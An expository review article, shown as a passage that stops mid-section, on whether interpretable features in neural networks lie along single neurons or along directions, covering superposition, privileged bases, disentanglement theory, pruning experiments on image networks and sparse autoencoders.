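# Neurons or directions: where to look for disentangled features, and what each choice means for compressing a network

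## Neurons, directions and what it means to disentangle them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called its activation vector, and each coordinate of that vector is a neuron, or unit. (In a convolutional network, long the standard kind for images, a neuron means a channel, which is one detector applied across the whole picture.) Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent, while compression researchers want to get the same output from fewer of them. Both have to decide what counts as a part of the network. The two main candidates are the single neuron and the direction, which usually mixes many neurons.

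The difference is easiest to see in a layer with two neurons, whose activation vectors can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper. One neuron is the horizontal axis, (1, 0), and the other is the vertical axis, (0, 1). Any other arrow of length one is also a direction, such as the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The distance an activation vector reaches along a direction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 1) and the diagonal, this is about 2.8. A rotation, meaning multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q (which here includes mirror images), swaps the axes for a different set and keeps all lengths and angles. It changes what each coordinate measures but loses no information, since multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes it.

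*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their direction vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A familiar example uses word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. On this view, a neuron that stands for one feature is a special case in which the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

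Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are common. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases.

A neuron can respond to several features for more than one reason. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own axis. If the layer stores three features, no rotation can do this, because there are only two axes. This is called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Researchers look for such features with learned dictionaries of directions,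 which can have more entries than the layer has neurons.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on which concepts a researcher looks for. The same post describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A simple way to do this is to approximate squares and use the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². The neurons then respond to x + y and to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find that every neuron mixes the two, although the sum and difference are arguably the natural features for this computation. The sum and difference lie along axes rotated 45 degrees from those of x and y.

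### Disentanglement by neuron and by direction

In a disentangled representation, separate units respond to separate concepts. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) define disentanglement as encouraging a "more bijective relationship" between neurons and a set of interpretable concepts, closer to one neuron per concept and one concept per neuron. Under this definition, entanglement is polysemanticity at the level of a whole layer. They class disentanglement as an intrinsic method because it shapes the network during training. One method they describe removes the correlations between a layer's features, then applies a learned rotation to align chosen concepts with chosen neurons.

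Concept vectors solve the same problem without changing the network. After training, the researcher looks for the direction that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing activations on images from a labelled set. Räuker and colleagues point out that tying a feature to a combination of neurons is strictly more general than tying it to one neuron. But a layer has a finite number of neurons and infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs something other than the layer's own coordinates to choose a direction. The survey also reports evidence that networks learn more concepts than a layer has linearly independent directions, and that one direction can represent unrelated concepts at different activation strengths.

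### Removing parts of a network

Pruning deletes parts of a network to reduce the memory and compute it needs, and the savings depend on which parts are deleted. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero. Every matrix keeps its shape, so the result, as *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) puts it, has "fewer parameters but the same number of neurons". A matrix of a million weights with 90% of them at zero still has a million entries, and ordinary hardware gains little unless the software can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels, attention heads or directions. Deleting one neuron removes a row from the matrix that feeds its layer and a column from the matrix that reads the layer's output, so both matrices shrink.

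A network can lose some neurons with almost no drop in performance. Räuker and colleagues call these neurons frivolous and, following *Frivolous Units* (2019), distinguish prunable neurons from redundant ones. A neuron is prunable if the network works as well after ablation, which here means setting the neuron's activity to zero. It is redundant if other neurons already carry its signal. For example, if neuron B always fires at exactly twice the level of neuron A, one can delete B and add twice its outgoing weights to A's, and the next layer receives the same input. Setting B to zero without adjusting A's weights could harm performance, so a redundant neuron may not be prunable. Conversely, a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero is prunable even if its activity resembles no other neuron's. *Frivolous Units* also shows experimentally that when researchers widen a network, the number of frivolous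 neurons tends to grow faster than the network does.

A researcher can spend a long time explaining a frivolous neuron, which contributes nothing. For this reason, Räuker and colleagues claim that compression and interpretation can guide each other. They cite one study in which the neurons left after compression were easier to interpret and performance changed only marginally, and another that used proxies for interpretability to decide which neurons to prune.

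That makes the link plausible but not guaranteed. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) compared networks pruned to different degrees, some by single connections and some by whole structures, and found a correlation of 0.092 between the pruning rate and an automatic interpretability score. The score may be unreliable, since networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could still do well on it. Deleting useless neurons leaves fewer neurons to explain, but it does not by itself make each remaining neuron respond to a single concept.

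### When the axes are special

If rotation loses no information, why would anyone expect concepts to sit on neurons at all? The usual answer is the nonlinearity. Many layers end with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, one coordinate at a time. Take the activation vector (1, −1). ReLU turns it into (1, 0), and a 45-degree turn then takes that to (0.71, 0.71). Now do the same two things in the other order. The turn takes (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), which has no negative coordinate, so ReLU leaves it alone. The results differ:

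| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then turn | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Turn, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

An operation f commutes with rotation if f(Qx) = Q f(x) for every vector x and every orthogonal matrix Q. ReLU does not, because it acts on each coordinate separately. A layer with such an operation has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. ReLU does commute with reordering the neurons, so their order does not matter. The test applies to a layer's fixed operations. Learned matrices generally do not commute with rotation either, but they can absorb it, since replacing a matrix W with WQᵀ when x is rotated to Qx leaves the output Wx unchanged.

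Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, sort the parts of a transformer by whether they have a privileged basis. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which process each position separately. The tokens (the pieces of text the model reads), the attention patterns and the MLP activations (the values after the block's nonlinearity and before its output matrix) all have a privileged basis by design.

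The architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes. Each block adds its output vector to this running sum, and later blocks read from it. All reading and writing goes through learned matrices, so one can rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get the same model back, though normalization steps need some extra care. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to look at the "neurons" of the residual stream. If its axes are arbitrary, a feature should be spread across all of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) estimate that each of the d coordinates should then hold about 1/√d of the feature's size, or just under 3% in their model with d = 1,280. However, they found that some coordinates of trained models stand out.

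A rotation that leaves the network's output unchanged is useful for compression. To delete a direction that is not an axis, one must first rotate the vectors so that it becomes one, then remove that coordinate. In the residual stream, the adjacent matrices can absorb the rotation. They cannot absorb a rotation between an MLP's input matrix and its nonlinearity, because the nonlinearity would then act on different numbers.

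A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Experiments on trained image classifiers suggest that features do line up with neurons to some degree. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

### Why data alone cannot choose the axes

Searching the data for statistically independent coordinates, without using the architecture, cannot identify the underlying factors if they are Gaussian. If two independent standard Gaussian factors produce the data, say the size and brightness of an object, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the coordinates by any angle therefore gives new coordinates that are also independent and Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component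 Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows this for observations X that are linear mixtures of hidden sources Z, X = AZ. If Z is standard Gaussian, the mixing matrix AQᵀ with sources QZ fits X exactly as well as A with Z, for every rotation Q.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem extends beyond the Gaussian. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one.

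The proof reduces every case to the round Gaussian cloud. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and converts each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. It then applies an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which mixes all the coordinates but leaves the cloud unchanged, and reverses the two conversions. For example, with two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale, rotates to (−0.71, 0.71), and converts back to (0.24, 0.76). Changing only the second original factor therefore changes both new ones.

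So a world with the original factors and a world with the scrambled ones can generate exactly the same observations. A method that uses only those observations gives the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is entangled in at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues say disentanglement may still work in practice, but it needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and real data that suit them. Their experiments support this. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without the true labels, they could not reliably tell which models had disentangled the factors well.

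Several kinds of extra assumption make the answer unique again. The classical one is that the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian. Forré shows that the sources are then unique up to order, scale, sign and shift. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian, helps explain why. For independent sources of equal variance, the excess kurtosis along a direction w is the sum of the sources' own values, each weighted by the fourth power of w's corresponding coordinate. For two uniform sources, it is −1.2 along each source's axis and −0.6 along the diagonal. The data are therefore least Gaussian along the axes, and an algorithm can search for those directions. For two Gaussian sources, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so the search cannot identify the axes.

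This clue disappears when the mixing can be nonlinear. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains, a function that acts on one source at a time can give that source any distribution, including a Gaussian one, so the freedom to rotate returns. The paper's remedy is structural sparsity, roughly the assumption that each source influences only some of the observed variables. Other remedies use more information. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes using an auxiliary variable, such as a time segment or a class label, that changes the distribution of the sources in sufficiently varied ways. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), the learner is given pairs of observations that share some factors but isn't told which ones, and this is enough under certain technical conditions.

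Some constraints also favor neurons over other directions. In the simulations of *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), single neurons came to respond to single factors when activity could not be negative and training penalized activity or large weights. A small example shows why this might happen. If two neurons carry two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, each neuron's average activity is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one coordinate run from −0.71 to 0.71. The network has to add 0.71 to keep that coordinate from going negative, and both neurons then have an average activity of 0.71. The mixed code carries the same information but requires more activity. Sparsity constraints did not have this effect in the simulations, which suggests that when ReLU helps disentangle factors, it does so by ruling out negative values.

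## Image networks: rotating the neurons and pruning the weights

In early attempts to understand image classifiers, researchers often took one neuron at a time, found the images that activated it most, and looked for what those images had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried the same procedure on random directions. For a neuron, they picked the images x whose activation vector φ(x) at a given layer had the largest dot product with the neuron's axis. For a random direction v, they used v in place of the axis.

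They did this in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in AlexNet, an early large classifier of photographs. In both, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron. For example, the top images for one random direction in the digit network were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

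The evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye. Images that lie far out along the same direction often have similar activation vectors, so they may look alike even if the direction doesn't correspond to a concept. The top images also show little about how a neuron or direction responds to the rest of the data, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

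In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgment by eye with a score. They assembled a data set called Broden, whose images are labeled for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

To test a neuron, they recorded its activation at every location in every image and found the level it exceeded only 0.5% of the time. The pixels above that level form the neuron's mask. For each concept, they computed the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's label divided by the number in either. A neuron with a ratio above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors counted once.

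A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because so small a mask cannot overlap much with a common concept. If cars filled 5% of all pixels, a neuron that fired only on cars would score at most 0.1. Other cutoffs changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

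Bau and colleagues ran the rotation test on the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, multiplied every activation vector by it, and scored the 256 new coordinates as if they were neurons. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If Q turns a plane by 90 degrees, for instance, Q^0.5 turns it by 45. The number of detected concepts fell as α grew, by 80% at the full rotation. If all directions were equally meaningful, a rotation would swap some concepts for others and leave their number about the same.

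The rotation need not reduce accuracy, since the rest of the network can undo it by first multiplying by Qᵀ. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers and retrained the top three from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore lose most of its interpretable neurons and still classify about as well.

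The extended version also gives a reason to distrust top images. For the concept "head", the top images for a mixture of neurons looked highly consistent, but across the whole data set the mixture overlapped less with labelled heads than a single neuron did.

How well neurons line up with concepts depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random starting weights, the number of concept detectors stayed about the same. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, reduced that number significantly. They guess that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more detected concepts at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. The training task also mattered, as a network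 trained to color in gray images developed almost no color detectors.

### Better axes than the neurons

The rotation test refutes the claim that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best directions available. A random direction is easy to outscore because, in a layer of 256 neurons, it typically puts a weight of about 1/16 on each neuron and is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any given concept. The score also misses concepts that several neurons represent jointly, and concepts that Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room.

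Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, looked for axes that are easier to interpret than the neurons. They reasoned that because many concepts exclude one another (a patch that shows a car does not show a plane or the sky), a good set of axes should give each image patch a high value on only a few axes. Their method learns perpendicular directions wᵢ, each with a threshold bᵢ, so that the dot product of wᵢ with a patch's activation vector exceeds bᵢ for only a small fraction of the directions. Concept labels are used only afterwards, to name and score the directions. In the last layers of several popular convolutional networks, the learned axes scored as more interpretable than the neurons, on measures that extend the one from Network Dissection.

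So the neurons of these networks are better than random axes but not the best ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in 12 language models, comparing the models' own axes with randomly rotated ones and with the best rotation found by a search. It cites work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) in which the neurons of different vision networks matched one another better than randomly rotated versions did. Matching neurons across networks needs no list of human concepts, so it avoids the gaps in Broden.

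### Pruning the weights of ResNet-50

A neuron that matches a concept may still matter little to the network's output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing neurons selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others. So pruning might spare the interpretable neurons or destroy them.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested whether pruning makes neurons easier to interpret by removing clutter, forces the network to represent several concepts in each neuron, or does neither. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored 2,048 units near the end of the network with the Network Dissection method, using a slightly stricter cutoff of 0.05.

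In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) remained. Up to that point, in all three training runs, the network was as accurate as the original and had about as many interpretable units. With further pruning, both measures began to fall. Accuracy was a percentage point lower with 10% of the weights left. The number of interpretable units fell slowly at first, which may be why the paper's abstract gives the limit as more than 90% of weights pruned. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than detectors for simpler concepts.

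Frankle and Bau also tracked individual units. After they pruned 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So about 56% of the original interpretable units kept their concept. That is a lot for a network retrained almost from the beginning, but the surviving weights restarted from the same early values each time, which probably helped units learn the same concepts again.

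The paper mistakenly describes its method as removing the weights with the "highest magnitudes". The standard technique it cites removes those with the smallest magnitudes, and the paper's results make sense only if the smallest weights were removed.

The larger limitation is that this was unstructured pruning, so all 2,048 units remained at every stage and could still match a concept. The experiment shows that most weights are unnecessary for keeping the detectors, but not which neurons the network could do without. Frankle and Bau suggest that if whole units were removed, the smaller layer might have room for fewer concepts. Or, if the removed units had never mattered, the layer might keep the same concepts and have a higher share of interpretable units.

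*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* comes closer to this missing test because it removes whole filters from some of its networks, and each filter produces one channel. But its interpretability score, which was barely related to the amount of pruning, depends only on the similarity between images that strongly activate a unit, so a network that could do little except tell colors apart might still score well.

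### Pruning a network trained to disentangle

ResNet-50 was not trained to separate concepts. A network whose units separated concepts more cleanly might be easier to prune, because information irrelevant to its task would be easier to isolate. Shneider, Rostami and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on classifiers built from a β-VAE in *Impact of Disentanglement on Pruning Neural Networks*.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input x into a short code z and reconstructs x from it. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², and the network draws the coordinate at random from the Gaussian with those values. A β-VAE is trained to minimize

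−E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second measures how much the encoder's distribution q differs from a fixed prior p, here a standard Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. It equals half the sum over coordinates of μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and a larger β puts a tighter limit on how much information the code can carry.

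This objective does not obviously favor any axes, since rotating the prior leaves it unchanged. If the encoder could output any Gaussian, one could rotate the code, have the decoder rotate it back, and get the same loss. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference for particular axes to a simplification in the encoder, which outputs a variance for each coordinate but no correlations between coordinates, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. Rotating a Gaussian with unequal variances usually makes its coordinates correlated, which this encoder cannot represent.

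Their example is a code with two coordinates, a and b, and a decoder that outputs (4a + b, −3a + b, 5a − b). Random noise in the code adds an expected squared error of 50σₐ² + 3σ_b², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The KL term penalizes small variances, which the example represents by fixing the product of the two variances. If the product is 1, the error is smallest when a, which affects the output more, has the smaller variance. The minimum error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

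Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to about 52.4. The code carries the same information, but both coordinates now matter a lot, so the encoder can't reduce the precision of either. The best rotation makes the two columns of the decoder's matrix perpendicular and lowers the error to about 23.2. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them.

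Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the restriction to a diagonal covariance. On dSprites, a data set of simple drawn shapes, a β-VAE scored 0.33 on a disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1. A version whose encoder could represent correlations scored 0.12, and a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. According to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, unsupervised disentanglement needs built-in preferences, and the diagonal covariance is one of them. But it ranks axes by how much they change the image, regardless of what they represent. If two factors change the image by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions, every rotation of their axes gives the same error, so the preference disappears.

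Shneider and colleagues attached a classifier to the code and trained everything together. They then removed the decoder, set half of the weights to zero, smallest first, and trained briefly again. They used MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | MNIST, unpruned | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR10, unpruned | CIFAR10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
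| Plain classifier | 98.2 | 97.3 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| β = 1 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| β = 3 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| β = 5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 47.2 | 51.3 |
| β = 10 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

On MNIST, the networks with a higher β lost less accuracy to pruning, which fits the idea. But results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points for the pruned network at β = 1. On CIFAR10, the apparent gain at β = 5 is smaller than the spread of about 10 points. At β = 10 the classifier did no better than chance, probably because the code no longer depended on the image. The plain classifier was the most accurate in every column and lost at most one point to pruning. The model files shrank by about two-thirds with or without a β-VAE, as expected when every network loses the same share of its weights.

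Shneider and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They used β as a proxy for disentanglement, which they never measured. They also treated the ordinary VAE (β = 1) as the entangled baseline, although its diagonal covariance already favors certain axes. A fairer baseline would let the encoder represent correlations, as in the dSprites experiment.

A more direct way to remove units from a VAE, which this experiment did not try, is to delete the coordinates of the code that training has shut down. Rolínek and colleagues describe how training typically does this to some coordinates, so that the encoder fills them with noise and the decoder doesn't use them. Deleting them, along with the parts of the matrices that produce and use them, would not affect the reconstruction.

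### Later studies of pruned image networks

More recent work covers more networks, but it doesn't always examine neurons or directions. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights until almost no weights were left. At each stage they computed attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction, and checked how much of the highlighted area fell on the labelled object.

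Accuracy and the maps improved together at "sweet spots" where 15% of the weights were removed from ResNet-18 and 25.8% from ResNet-50. One transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and the other had none. Under heavy pruning, the convolutional networks lost accuracy, but their maps stayed as good or got better. In the transformers, maps and accuracy more often declined together. These results don't establish whether the neurons became easier to interpret, because a map can fall squarely on the object even if every neuron responds to a mixture of concepts.

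Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, looked at directions instead. They pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of photographs, and at each stage broke its activations down into a small set of concept directions. For the class "parachute", the directions in the unpruned network picked out features such as bright canopies against the sky. They still did with 10 to 20% of the weights removed, but from 30% on they increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% in the unpruned network to 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed.

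If that is right, concept directions can become less distinct long before accuracy drops, whereas the neurons of ResNet-50 kept their concepts as long as accuracy held. But the evidence comes from one class, judged by eye, much as in the first experiments on random directions. The method also finds new directions at each stage, so the change may partly reflect which directions it found.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison, using a vision transformer and a control that the other studies lacked. Researchers usually train a network further after pruning it, and this fine-tuning changes the network by itself, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons that mattered most in the last block and measured how well each one separated that class from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The average was 0.853 in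 the original network, 0.773 in the fine-tuned unpruned copy and 0.791 in a fine-tuned network with 70% of its weights removed. Without the control, the drop caused by fine-tuning would have looked like an effect of pruning. Directions from a learned dictionary did not separate classes better after pruning either.

Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or other internal components) that could reproduce the network's decisions about a class. These sets made up 15.0% of all nodes in the original network and 15.8% in the network with 70% of its weights removed. The pruned network's sets contained about a third as many weights as the original's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

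Like the ResNet-50 experiment, this pruning left every node in place, but Zhang also tested the effect of losing nodes. After Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average activity, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, networks with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. Removing weights had made the networks much more sensitive to losing nodes, though choosing the least useful nodes would surely do less harm than choosing at random.

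## Sparse dictionaries: more features than neurons

The image experiments compared neurons with random rotations and with learned perpendicular axes. Under superposition, none of these can give every feature its own axis.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a plane, along the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart, and rotating the plane doesn't change that. Since the axes are 90 degrees apart, at most one of the three features can lie on an axis. If "scissors" does, "rock" and "paper" each mix both axes. In general, d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions. Giving each of the three features its own number therefore takes a list of three directions for a two-dimensional space. Researchers call a list with more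 directions than dimensions an overcomplete dictionary.

### Toy models of superposition

To find out when a network would store features this way, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

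h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimizes the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always present. But as Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the network began to store more than m of them, along overlapping directions.

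The smallest case, two equally important features and one dimension, shows why. Suppose each feature is present 10% of the time. If the network stores one feature and always guesses the average value of the other, the expected squared error is about 0.031. The network could instead store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. When the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are right. Errors arise only when both features are present, which happens 1% of the time, so the expected error is about 0.003. If both features were always present, sharing the dimension would be worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.08.

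Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups with regular shapes, and different groups were perpendicular to one another. To describe the groups, they calculated each feature's share of a dimension by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features (itself included) with its direction. For each feature in a triangle of unit vectors, this share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔.

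| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

They suspected that these shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, because its features were independent and all alike. When they made one feature in a pentagon rare enough, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs.

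The amount of superposition also depends on the architecture. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, which split a layer into separate parts and send each input to only a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson repeated the toy experiments with such networks in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). For the same total number of parameters, networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The ordinary network had more superposition and rebuilt its input more accurately, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

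### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one could try to train networks without it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, in some cases only one. The neurons still responded to several features.

They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features,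 even though nothing is in superposition.

So they left the language model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. Each entry i in an SAE's dictionary has a direction dᵢ of length one and, for any activation vector x, a strength fᵢ. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder uses them to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

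The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x, takes the dot product with the entry's own encoder vector eᵢ, adds a number cᵢ, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training adjusts all of these values to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. Without it, the answer would not be unique. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) could mean "rock" at strength 1, or "rock" at 2 with "paper" and "scissors" at 1 each, because the three directions add up to zero. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the simpler reading. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing have worked out when a sparse list can be recovered from fewer numbers than it has entries.

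As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths it keeps. With λ = 0.2, a lone feature whose true strength is 1 gets a strength of 0.9. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes other variants, including one that shares a budget of active entries across a batch of inputs and one that learns a threshold for each entry.

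The encoder computes all the strengths in a single pass, which is fast but sometimes inaccurate. Suppose it uses the three feature directions as its weights, with no offsets. Given "rock" alone, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct answer. Given "rock" and "paper" together, the activation vector is (1, 0), and the encoder outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. No other choice of weights fixes this for every combination. To compute the strength of "rock" correctly whether or not another feature is present, its encoder vector would have to be perpendicular to both "paper" and "scissors", but the only such vector in a plane is zero. Sparse coding is slower because it searches for the best strengths for each input separately, but it can get this case right.

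The general approach is older than SAEs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 study of word embeddings in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. People were right 57% of the time when the groups came from the original coordinates and 71% of the time when the groups came from sparse codes.

### Features against neurons in a one-layer model

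Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. The MLP activations have a privileged basis, which can encourage features to align with neurons, so this was a fair setting for testing whether individual neurons are disentangled.

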